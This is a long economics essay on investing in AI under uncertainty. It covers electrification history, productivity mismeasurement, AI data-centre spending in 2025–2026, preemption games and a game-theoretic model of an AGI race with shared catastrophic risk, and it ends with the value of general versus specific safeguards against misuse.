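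Spillovers also occur between the industries. Suppose the improvement costs 70, nine of the applications cost 6 each and the tenth costs 8. The whole project is worth 150 − 62 − 70 = 18. The tenth industry stays out because it would spend 8 and keep only 7.5, and it has no reason to consider the other industries' losses. The developer can then expect 67.5 in fees, less than its cost of 70, so it cancels the improvement and each of the other nine industries loses a profit of 1.5.

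The developer's revenue depends on how much more its customers will pay in total for a better model. The developer doesn't need to know how customers will use it, because each industry works that out for itself. For example, a chipmaker can plan its next chip from the growth in its orders without knowing anything about the hearing aids that may contain it.

The formal model, however, assumes that each industry knows what its application will be worth. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that later theorists also often assumed perfect foresight. These models explain how a developer can profit from uses that its customers understand, but they give much less guidance on the harder case of valuing uses that nobody has thought of yet.

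### Forty years from the dynamo to the factory floor

By the late 1980s, companies had spent heavily on computers, yet productivity was growing slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation by comparing computers with electric power. In 1900, some two decades after the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT* (2023), a newsletter article on David's work. Steam engines supplied around 80% (Devine 1983). By 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, electric motors supplied about 78%.

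The gains were slow to arrive, then came quickly. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity (the output that producers get from a given amount of labour and capital) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

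A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central engine through heavy overhead shafts and belts. Owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one department without stopping the rest. Many owners waited because their old factories still worked. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914. A buyer in 1900 who compared only the fuel costs of steam and electricity would have missed most of the benefit.

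Electricity wasn't the only cause. After mass immigration from Europe ended, American industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than they had been a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to reorganise. They could also hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates. British factories had electrified about as fully as American ones by the end of the 1930s, but their productivity growth rose only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. An investor could have correctly predicted how far electricity would spread and still badly misjudged its value in each country.

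### Uses that the inventors missed

Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) collects cases in which the people closest to an invention failed to see its main use. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to communications. The best transatlantic telephone cable in 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. With lasers and optical fibre, the cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

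Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages to places wires couldn't reach, such as ships. When Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, the *New York Times* reported it on an inside page and suggested it might improve hearing aids. Doctors first used beta blockers for two heart conditions and by the 1990s were prescribing them for more than 20 conditions, including alcoholism.

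Some of these errors came from underestimating how much a technology would improve. Before 1950, experts thought a few computers would meet the whole world's needs, which was a fair judgement of machines that filled a room and relied on 18,000 vacuum tubes. AI developers are better placed to avoid this error, because scaling laws give them some idea of how much their models will improve. The lawyers at Bell Labs, by contrast, failed to foresee a separate invention, the optical fibre that made lasers useful to a telephone company. Scaling laws can't predict the outside inventions that will make a model's new abilities valuable.

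Rosenberg acknowledged that this evidence is anecdotal, and all the cases are technologies that turned out to be important. Most attempts at innovation fail, so the history of the laser doesn't show that an invention with no known use will turn out to have one. Rosenberg thought foreseeing uses was unlikely to get much easier. He advised governments to support a variety of technologies and decide in stages instead of committing early to one large project.

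### Investment that the statistics miss

A company that adopts a new technology often has to retrain its staff and change how they work. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that national statistics miss much of this investment, which makes productivity look too low at first and too high later.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who make 100 machines a day. It moves ten employees to work on a new ordering system, and output falls to 90 machines. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten employees are still producing something valuable. When they return to their old jobs, the new system helps the firm make 105 machines a day. Statisticians count the whole increase as higher productivity, although part of it is a return on the earlier investment. On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J.

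For the growth rate, the error from one type of investment is

true growth − measured growth = m × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

where m is the value of unmeasured investment that accompanies each measured dollar, and s is measured investment as a share of output. Suppose m is 2 and s is 2%. If investment grows by 30% a year and the stock by 10%, the statistics understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points. Later, s might be 4% and investment might grow by only 5% while the stock grows by 10%. The statistics would then overstate growth by 0.4 points. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same rate.

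To estimate m, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared firms' market values with the assets on their books. If an extra dollar of measured software goes with an extra $3 of market value, they infer that the firm also has $2 of unmeasured assets or installation costs. After correcting for software and computer hardware, they put the level of American productivity 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. This implies that official figures understated annual productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points between those dates. Software had a larger effect than hardware.

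The effect of AI was still small then. In the 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared growth in 2010–2017 with growth in 2000–2007 and found a shortfall worth $107 billion of output in 2017. For AI to explain the whole shortfall, firms would have had to make $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment for each measured dollar they spent on AI. The researchers considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI spending was much lower.

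The method depends on share prices being roughly right. If investors are too optimistic about technology firms, or if those firms are valuable because they face little competition, the estimates will count some of that extra value as unmeasured investment.

### Booms and crashes without foolish investors

Share prices have often risen and fallen sharply during technological revolutions. Pástor and Veronesi, in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), show how this could happen even if every investor were rational.

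In their model, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be on average. While only a few small firms use it, investors can spread their money across many other shares, so the technology's failure would do them little harm. Good early results raise expected profits, and so share prices, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. An investor's wages, pension and other shares would then depend on the same uncertain technology, and diversifying would no longer help. Investors therefore demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

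Suppose a share is expected to pay $5 a year forever and investors require a return of 5%. The share is worth 5/0.05 = $100. Good news raises the expected payment to $8 a year and the price to $160. If adoption then looks likely and investors require 10%, the price falls to $80, even though they still expect $8 a year.

In hindsight, the rise and fall in share prices around such a technology looks like a bubble. Investors at the time couldn't have predicted the fall, because they didn't know that the economy would adopt the technology. Pástor and Veronesi found support for their model in American share prices during the spread of railways (1830–1861) and the internet (1992–2005).

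Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, doubt that this explains real bubbles. With the original paper's main settings, they find that a bubble appears only if adoption is limited to one fixed date, and that bubbles are not a natural result when firms can choose when to adopt. They also found no evidence in the dotcom bubble of the pattern that only this explanation predicts. The case for this rational explanation is therefore fairly weak, but a fall in AI shares still wouldn't by itself show that investors had been foolish or that AI had turned out to be less useful than they expected.

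### Can anyone test the idea?

The economists Richard Lipsey, Cliff Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed four characteristics of a general-purpose technology: wide scope for improvement, a broad range of uses, a role in many products and processes, and strong links with other technologies. Their examples include the waterwheel, lasers, the internet and the factory system. David and Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand", because history may be too short to contain so many separate revolutions.

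Investors also can't count a technology's uses until people have found them, so it is much easier to classify electricity as a general-purpose technology now than it would have been in 1885.

Growth data are hard to interpret too. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models growth as a series of cycles. In the first phase of each cycle, productivity grows slowly or even falls while firms invest in complementary inputs, and in the second it grows quickly. But productivity would also grow slowly if a new technology were not very useful. Almost any growth record fits the model unless a theorist gives a date by which growth should speed up or measures the complementary investment directly. Economists have also offered other explanations for the slow phase, including mismeasurement, outdated skills and the risks of adopting early, and a slow start doesn't show which is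 right.

Ristuccia and Solomou examined the link between electrification and productivity in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002). Their 2014 article compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity from electrification. This is a serious problem for the claim that general-purpose technologies reliably produce a surge in productivity, but less of one for the weaker claim that they can do so where firms, workers and public policy are ready.

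David and Wright estimated that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electrification had through its factories at the start of the twentieth century. They thought this made it too early to be disappointed with computers, but did not justify predicting that a surge would follow.

### Where AI stands

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast general-purpose technologies with inventions like the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until most people had one. General-purpose technologies have longer-lasting effects because they keep improving and lead to other inventions. Kishtainy (2025) writes in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that such technologies often bring a new method of invention.

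AI clearly meets the test of continued improvement, as the growth of METR's time horizons shows. There is also some evidence that AI has become a method of invention, since METR attributed much of the recent speedup at Anthropic to AI's help with research. However, this evidence comes from only one company and one field, AI research.

The evidence on breadth is more mixed. Field tests have found productivity gains in writing, programming and call centres. The rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue shows strong demand. It doesn't show how many industries have built something new around AI, because a few uses, such as programming, could account for much of the revenue.

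Programming also shows why a large gain in one activity can produce a much smaller gain in finished products. Suppose writing code is 40% of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes it three times as fast. The total work falls to 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 73% of what it was, so the same team can release about 36% more programs. Even if writing code took no time, the team could release only 67% more unless it also became faster at testing, reviewing and deciding what to build. Releasing more programs also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them.

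Earlier technologies required similar changes. Steam power meant moving workers into factories, and computers meant reorganising offices (IMF, 2025). AI could spread faster than electricity did because it reaches customers over networks and devices they already have. Companies still have to decide which work to hand over to AI, who checks it and who is responsible for mistakes. Their spending on these changes is hard to measure because their accounts record most of it as ordinary wages.

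### Who gets the money

A technology can be very valuable to society and still be a bad investment. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations since 1948. Competition passed most of the rest on to customers through lower prices.

Suppose a new AI model will almost certainly create 500 of value for society and will cost 40 to train. The developer breaks even if it captures 8% of the value, loses 30 if it captures 2%, and gains 60 if it captures 20%. Being sure of the 500 doesn't help the developer much if it can't tell which share to expect.

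Early investors can lose their share in several ways. The American companies RCA and Ampex pioneered the video recorder but gave up before they had a usable product for the home. Matsushita and Sony then made thousands of small improvements and won the market. Rosenberg notes that some American developers had also seen the home market, but lacked the Japanese firms' confidence that they could cut costs far enough. A newer technology can also take over. The prospects of communication satellites worsened unexpectedly in the 1980s, when optical fibre offered far more capacity. Older technologies may also improve under pressure. After steamships appeared, builders of sailing ships cut the crews their ships needed by at least two-thirds.

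An investor who can estimate the total value without knowing the uses may still need to know something about them to estimate its own share. A developer can charge more for uses where rivals' models perform badly or switching would be expensive for customers. If most of the value comes from tasks that any good model can do, competition will drive the price down towards the cost of running the model.

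### Whether people find harmful uses in the same way

Criminals can build on a core technology as other customers do. A better model raises the return to developing frauds or methods of breaking into computers, including ones the model's developer hasn't thought of. People have also been poor at identifying future dangers. In a comment published with Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr recalled that many people in the mid-20th century feared that new technology would give a central government total control. Most didn't foresee the decentralised communication that came instead.

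A developer may learn about new benefits from its sales figures, because customers who find a profitable use buy more of the product. However, criminals try to hide what they are doing, so the developer may learn about new harms only from victims or its own investigations.

Harmful uses may also arrive sooner. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to rebuild their factories. A thief who uses AI to write convincing messages doesn't need to reorganise a large company, although the company may have to change its procedures to stop the thief. The long delays with electricity are therefore a poor guide to how much time people will have to prepare for harm from AI. Some harmful uses, such as making a biological weapon, would still need scarce skills or equipment.

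The developer's incentives differ as well. Suppose it collects half of its customers' gains and pays for none of the harm to outsiders. If a model costs 60 to train, brings customers gains of 100 and harms nobody, the developer won't train it, although doing so would make society better off by 40. If a model costs 40, brings the same gains and does 120 of harm to outsiders, the developer will train it, although doing so will make society worse off by 60. Whether developers invest too little or too much in AI therefore depends partly on harmful uses that nobody has found yet.

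## Why AI developers commit capital early

A large data centre takes years to plan, build and connect to the power grid, so an AI developer has to order computing capacity before it knows what its future models will do or who will pay for them. It pays for idle machines if it orders too much and has to turn customers away if it orders too little.

### The build-out of 2025 and 2026

Developers rent much of their computing from a few very large companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Together they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. All four now expect to spend more in 2026 than either they or Fitzgerald forecast in January.

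| Company | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |

The October forecasts total $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft's was $5 billion lower than in July, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

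Spending will probably rise again in 2027. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in April that it expected a significant increase, according to *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026). Its cloud business then had $462 billion in orders, and it expected just over half of them to become revenue within two years. *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (钛媒体, 2026), an article from the Chinese business press, reports that by October the big cloud companies had orders reaching into 2028. It also reports that Microsoft was issuing debt and that the companies had negative free cash flow for the first time in years, meaning their operations brought in less cash than they spent on new assets.

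Anthropic depends on suppliers of computing capacity, and estimates of what it owes them vary with the contracts included. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and up to $750 billion when chip leases are included. Some of the contracts run for 20 years. Between $125 billion and $150 billion is for capacity that will become available between 2028 and 2031. That capacity will run models that nobody has designed yet.

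Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Together, the cash and the share sale would cover about a third of Forlini's total. Suppliers may finance part of the rest, including up to $42 billion from the chipmaker Broadcom. But most of the money has to come from future customers, and by June customers had committed by contract to only about $10.8 billion in purchases. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which passes some of the risk to them.

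### The argument that underinvesting is riskier

Sundar Pichai, CEO of Google and Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, because Google could find other uses for any spare infrastructure. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. According to Fortune, Pichai defended the spending again in February 2026, citing demand for Google's cloud services as evidence that it was already paying off.

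There is good evidence of a shortage of computing capacity. Microsoft said in April that it expected to lack capacity for the rest of 2026. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst said a shortage would force Anthropic to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer computing elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price.

But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of demand in 2029. Pichai's argument is also stronger for Google than for a company like Anthropic, because Google can use spare machines for its search engine and other services, and pays for them from an established business. The cloud companies' orders are less certain than they look, since they include promises from AI developers whose customers can leave.

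Investors have reacted differently to this spending. In April, Meta and Alphabet both raised their spending forecasts, and in after-hours trading Meta's shares fell by more than 6% while Alphabet's rose by almost 7%. Gerut attributed the difference to the growth of Alphabet's cloud business. 钛媒体 reported that Alphabet's shares also fell sharply in late October. Anthropic's finances carry a further risk because they are partly circular. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing, own shares in it and buy its models. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Anthropic would struggle to pay these suppliers just as their investments in it lost value, and it would find it harder to sell shares or borrow.

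### What is sunk and what can be reused

Minimum contract payments that a developer hasn't yet made are nearly as hard to escape as money already spent on training is to recover, but the developer can use the chips for other work. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went to serving customers and most of the rest to research.

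Anthropic can move chips between research and serving customers, which gives it some protection against bad forecasts, especially when they are too low. If demand is higher than expected, it can move chips from research to customers, though this may delay its next model. If demand is lower, researchers can use the spare chips, but their work won't bring in money in time to pay the bill for them.

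Anthropic has also spent years building software that moves work between four families of chips. Under Kreps's theory, this would count as paying for a longer menu, which makes sense for a company that doesn't know what it will want to run. But software can't make every machine suitable for every job. Training a very large model requires many chips with fast connections between them, while smaller sites can serve customers. A developer that orders the wrong mix may have some machines sitting idle while it runs short of others. Form uncertainty therefore hurts the investor too, because the best hardware to buy depends on which abilities customers will want.

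Some contracts are easier to leave than their size suggests. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or up to about $45 billion, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. SpaceX trains its own models and rents out part of its computing. It would most want to end the agreement when computing is scarce, which is when Anthropic would most need the machines.

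How fast chips lose value is less clear. In 2025 Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half. A chip's value in the accounts can also differ a lot from its resale price. If the price of equivalent new computing power fell by 30% a year, a chip that cost $100 could be matched for $34 after three years, but accounts based on a six-year life would still value it at $50.

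Buyers normally have a strong reason to wait when prices are falling, but prices don't always fall. In April Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned spending to higher component prices. By waiting, a developer would learn more about prices, demand and its rivals, but it still wouldn't know what a model that hasn't been trained yet will be able to do.

### When revenue arrives a year late

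Suppose a developer orders capacity that costs $10 billion a year for four years. After its other costs, it expects $5 billion of revenue in the first year, rising by $5 billion a year until the capacity is fully used. The forecast amounts turn out to be correct, but each arrives a year late. The figures below are in billions of dollars and ignore interest.

| Year | Payment | Revenue on time | Running total | Revenue a year late | Running total |
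|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | −5 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | −5 | 5 | −15 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 10 | −15 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 | −10 |

The delay turns a gain of $10 billion into a loss of $10 billion. It also triples the cash the developer needs to survive, from $5 billion to $15 billion. A developer with $8 billion in reserve would run out of money in the first year, even if it had correctly forecast the eventual size of its market.

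Renting out idle machines would reduce the developer's loss. In the late case, the developer leaves the equivalent of two and a half years of its full capacity unused, which costs it $25 billion. If it could rent out that capacity for 40% of what it pays, it would recover $10 billion and break even. But if revenue is late for every developer, they will all have machines to rent out at once, and the price may be far below 40%.

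Suppose the developer can start the contract a year later and pay for only three years. If revenue is late, the developer breaks even instead of losing $10 billion. If revenue is on time and the customers it turned away in the first year come back, the developer gains $15 billion instead of $10 billion. So ordering early is worthwhile only if the developer would permanently lose customers in a shortage.

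With even odds that revenue will arrive on time, ordering early is better if the shortage would cost the developer more than a third of its later revenue. If the developer is 80% sure that revenue will arrive on time, the threshold falls to a sixth. These figures assume that suppliers will still have capacity to sell a year later at the same price, which is doubtful in a shortage. Pichai's claim is therefore plausible for a developer whose customers would be hard to win back, but isn't true of every developer.

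### How a rival uses up the value of waiting

Waiting is also worth less if a rival can take the opportunity first. In the earlier example of a project that cost 100, investing at once was worth 20 and waiting for the news was worth 40. If a rival has a probability q of taking the whole market in the meantime, waiting is worth 40 × (1 − q). Investing at once is then the better choice when q exceeds 50%.

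Competition can push two firms to act much earlier than either would alone. Suppose the first firm to launch a product will gain 40 if it launches in three years, 20 in two years and nothing in one year, because the technology is still improving. The other firm gets nothing. A firm with no rival would wait three years. With a rival, each firm would rather launch slightly before the other, so the planned date gets earlier until launching first gains no more than coming second, and the whole value of waiting is lost. Economists call this a preemption game, and Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published a standard analysis of it in 1985.

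AI developers compete in this way for computing as well as for customers. Anthropic wrote in its filing that its cloud suppliers, which develop AI themselves, could put their own needs first. A developer that reserves capacity early secures its own supply and leaves less for others. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's plan also depends on using AI to speed up its own research, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If research done with today's models produces better models sooner, an early lead could grow, leaving developers that wait further behind.

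### Why rivals sometimes wait

Competition doesn't always remove the incentive to wait. Helen Weeds showed this in 2002 with a model of two firms competing for a patent whose value keeps changing. The firm that starts research first may not finish first, because success depends partly on luck. If the uncertainty is large enough, both firms may hold back, each knowing that if it started, the other would too. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) recounts Weeds's comparison to a marathon in which the runners keep pace with one another and put off the sprint.

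Suppose two firms are competing for a patent that is worth 100 now but will be worth 160 next year, and research costs each firm 30. A firm that starts now has a 55% chance of winning if its rival follows immediately, so starting is worth 55 − 30 = 25. The rival will follow, because its 45% chance is worth 45 − 30 = 15. If both wait until next year and start together, each can expect 80 − 30 = 50, so neither wants to start now.

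This restraint depends on the head start being small. If starting now gave a firm an 80% chance of winning, its rival would expect to lose 10 by following and would stay out. The first firm could then expect 100 − 30 = 70, which is more than it would get by waiting. Restraint also depends on trust, because even with the small head start, a firm that is sure its rival will start now should start too.

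The evidence is mixed on how much a head start matters in AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026, yet Anthropic's revenue grew 45% that quarter. Being behind for a few months didn't ruin the company, but developers are spending as if they expect a longer delay to do much more harm.

### When both players would suffer the same catastrophe

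Tan adds a danger that falls on everyone. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do all human cognitive work. V is the value of a safe system and I is the cost of deploying it. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other player, the follower, gets a share S of the value. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each player suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

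leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following, and leading is better once V exceeds

V_P = I / [(1 − 2S) × π]

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. Each player prefers leading to following if V is above 10/0.8 = 12.5, but leading has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (10 + 0.2 × 100)/0.8 = 37.5. If V is 30, the leader's expected payoff is 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and the follower's is −20. A player that is sure the other is about to deploy should therefore deploy first, even though its expected payoff is negative.

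Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". Raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the upper limit to 262.5 but leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players race at an expected loss. With D at 100, a planner who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice and wait until V reached (10 + 2 × 20)/0.8 = 62.5.

Early spending makes this worse, because I includes only what the player still has to pay. If a developer has already spent 8 of the 10 on capacity that it can't sell, it will prefer to lead once V is above 2.5.

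### Whether the danger really cancels

The catastrophe term cancels only because Tan compares leading and following at the same moment. In Tan's own model, more research time makes the system safer, so a large enough catastrophe does deter a player from going first if holding back gives more time for safety research. Suppose a player who holds back expects the rival to deploy later, when the chance of safety has risen from 80% to 90%. With D at 100 and V at 30, waiting is worth −10 and leading now is worth −6, so the player still goes first. With D at 1,000, waiting is worth −100 and leading now is worth −186, so the player waits.

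Equal risk is another strong assumption. If a player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, the advantage of leading grows by D multiplied by the difference between the two systems' probabilities of being safe. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and cites leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI who have justified moving quickly partly on the grounds that they are more careful. A player that gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70% gets a premium of 10 when D is 100, enough to make it willing to deploy at any positive V. A larger D now speeds up the race, and if both rivals believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. A player that thought its rival was more careful would hold back for longer, but few developers seem to think this.

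Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because the winner would dominate every economic and military field. Today's AI market isn't like that, as Anthropic's third quarter shows, though Tan's claim is about a much more powerful system. The result is quite sensitive to this assumption. If the follower gets 20% of the value, the threshold at which players start to race rises from 12.5 to about 21. At 40% it reaches 62.5, the same as the planner's threshold.

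The biggest question is what each player expects the other to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon for the research organisation RAND, models two players who each choose whether to race. By Tan's summary, it finds that both can stably hold back if the expected harm from an unsafe system exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the model describes the situation before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each player assumes the other will speed up.

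Tan's payoffs show how close the two models are. Suppose both players get zero if neither deploys. When V is 30, a player who trusts the other to hold back should also hold back, since zero is better than −6. A player who expects the other to deploy should go first, since −6 is better than −20. Racing and restraint are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. When V is 50, leading is worth 10, so each player wants to deploy even if the other holds back, even though their combined loss would be 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone can't solve.

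One situation changes to the other at 37.5, the upper limit of the suicide region. So Tan predicts a race at an expected loss in the same region where mutual restraint could hold. A larger D widens this region, which makes restraint possible in more cases. Tan has shown that fear of the catastrophe may not stop a race between players who are each sure the other won't stop, but not that the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant.

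Agreements to slow down may therefore be more useful than Tan suggests, provided each side can check what the other is doing. Tan accepts that monitoring would help while both players are far from AGI, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind can take time to work on safety. When they are close to AGI, monitoring could instead reduce safety, because a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic won't slow down alone and thinks the whole industry would have to do it together, as one would expect from a player in a game where restraint is worthwhile only if the others join in.

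### Liability and shared prizes

Tan proposes two ways of changing the payoffs. One is to make the leader pay a penalty if its system is unsafe. The follower doesn't pay it, so the penalty doesn't cancel out. In the example with D at 100, a penalty of 50 raises the point at which players start to race from 12.5 to (10 + 0.2 × 50)/0.8 = 25. A penalty of 200, or twice D, raises it to the planner's 62.5.

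No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and courts might not survive to collect the money. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. This would work best for severe disasters that society could survive. However, the penalty in the formula depends on whether the system is actually unsafe, while a developer would lose the deposit for deploying a safe system without a certificate and keep it after deploying an unsafe one certified by mistake. A lot therefore depends on how good the tests are. A developer that expected to dominate the world might also consider the deposit worth losing.

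Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, a commitment to distribute very large profits from AI. The follower's share needed to make players wait as long as the planner would is

S* = (1 − π) × D / [I + 2 × (1 − π) × D]

In the example this is 20/50, or 40%. With D at 1,000 it is about 49%. At 50%, nobody wants to go first, because the follower gets half the value without paying for deployment. Tan thinks it is acceptable to err toward too high a share, since a delay does limited harm while the harm from ruin may be unlimited, but doing so could postpone a system that would benefit both sides.

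A promise to share the winnings is also hardest to enforce when it matters most, because the more completely the winner dominates, the less anyone else can do to make it pay. The promise would be more credible if rivals exchanged shares in one another's companies before anyone knew who would win, although competition authorities might object.

Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI disaster, would slow the race unless it led to measures like these. If the disaster only convinces people that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, D rises but still cancels out. But it might also convince developers that their systems are less likely to be safe. If their estimate of π, the probability of safety, fell from 80% to 40%, the threshold for racing would double from 12.5 to 25, because an unsafe system wins them nothing.

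## How much to pay for protection before a danger appears

How much to spend on protection depends on what the protection costs, how much harm it would prevent, and how quickly the developer could respond without it. The example below uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units of money, to show how uncertainty about the danger's form affects the decision.

### One danger with N possible forms

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer's next model will have a dangerous capability. The capability could take any of N equally likely forms, and at most one will appear. If the developer waits for the capability to appear before building a defence, the defence costs 10 and takes 12 months to build, and the capability causes harm worth 20 a month in the meantime. The total loss if the capability appears is 10 + 12 × 20 = 250, so the expected loss is 125.

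Specific preparation costs 15 per form and removes the whole loss if that form appears. General preparation costs 50 and cuts the response time to 4 months whichever form appears. With general preparation, the loss if a danger appears would be 10 + 4 × 20 = 90, and the expected loss would be 45.

A risk-neutral decision maker would pay up to the amount by which a measure lowers the expected loss. The general measure is worth 125 − 45 = 80, however many forms the danger could take. A single specific measure is worth 125/N.

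| Possible forms (N) | Worth of one specific measure | Net gain from covering every form | Net gain from the general measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 110 | 30 |
| 3 | 41.7 | 80 | 30 |
| 6 | 20.8 | 35 | 30 |
| 7 | 17.9 | 20 | 30 |
| 8 | 15.6 | 5 | 30 |
| 100 | 1.25 | −1,375 | 30 |

Buying a specific measure for every form is best if there are six or fewer forms, and the general measure is best if there are seven or more. With seven or eight forms, each specific measure is still worth more than it costs, so a developer that never considered the general measure would buy all the specific ones and gain less than it would from the general measure.

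The general measure puts the developer in much the same position as an investor, because the measure's value depends on the total danger and not on how that danger is divided among forms. It also makes specific measures less valuable. Once the developer can respond in 4 months, the remaining expected loss is only 45, so a specific measure against one of N forms is worth 45/N, which is less than its cost if N is more than three.

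Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, modelled a similar choice in counterterrorism, where a government can guard separate sites or spend on border defence and intelligence, which protect all of them. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, point out that officials find it fairly easy to decide which sites to strengthen, but much harder to weigh strengthening a site against reducing the chance that weapons are smuggled in. When they applied their model to important sites in Wisconsin, its plan was in some cases substantially better than the way officials had divided the budget.

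Terrorists can also choose their target after seeing the defences, as *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) assumes. Criminals who misuse an AI model can do the same. If the danger can take six forms and chance determines which, covering five costs 75 and saves about 104. If a criminal can pick the sixth form, covering five saves nothing. A criminal who finds a form that the developer hasn't thought of could make all six specific measures useless, but the general measure would still be worth 80 if it worked on the new form.

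### What a forecast of the form is worth

Suppose a forecaster could tell the developer which form the capability will take if it appears. The developer would then buy one specific measure for 15 and gain 110. With seven or more possible forms, the developer would gain 30 from the general measure without the forecast, so the forecast is worth 80. The general measure is also worth 80, but only by coincidence. With two possible forms, the forecast is worth 15, because the developer would otherwise buy both specific measures and now needs only one.

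A forecast that only narrows the list of possible forms may be worth much less. Narrowing a hundred forms to seven is worth nothing here, because the general measure is still the best choice. Narrowing them to six is worth 5, and to three is worth 50.

Forecasts can also be wrong. If there are a hundred forms and the forecaster names the right one 60% of the time, specific preparation for the named form gains 0.6 × 125 − 15 = 60, so the forecast is worth 30. If the forecaster is right less than a third of the time, the developer should ignore the forecast and buy the general measure.

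These figures partly support the specialists who ranked research on forecasting new abilities first among 105 areas. If a research project has a 25% chance of producing a perfect forecast and otherwise produces nothing, the developer should pay up to 20 for it. The developer should pay less if criminals would respond to the new defence by switching to another form.

### Forms that nobody has named

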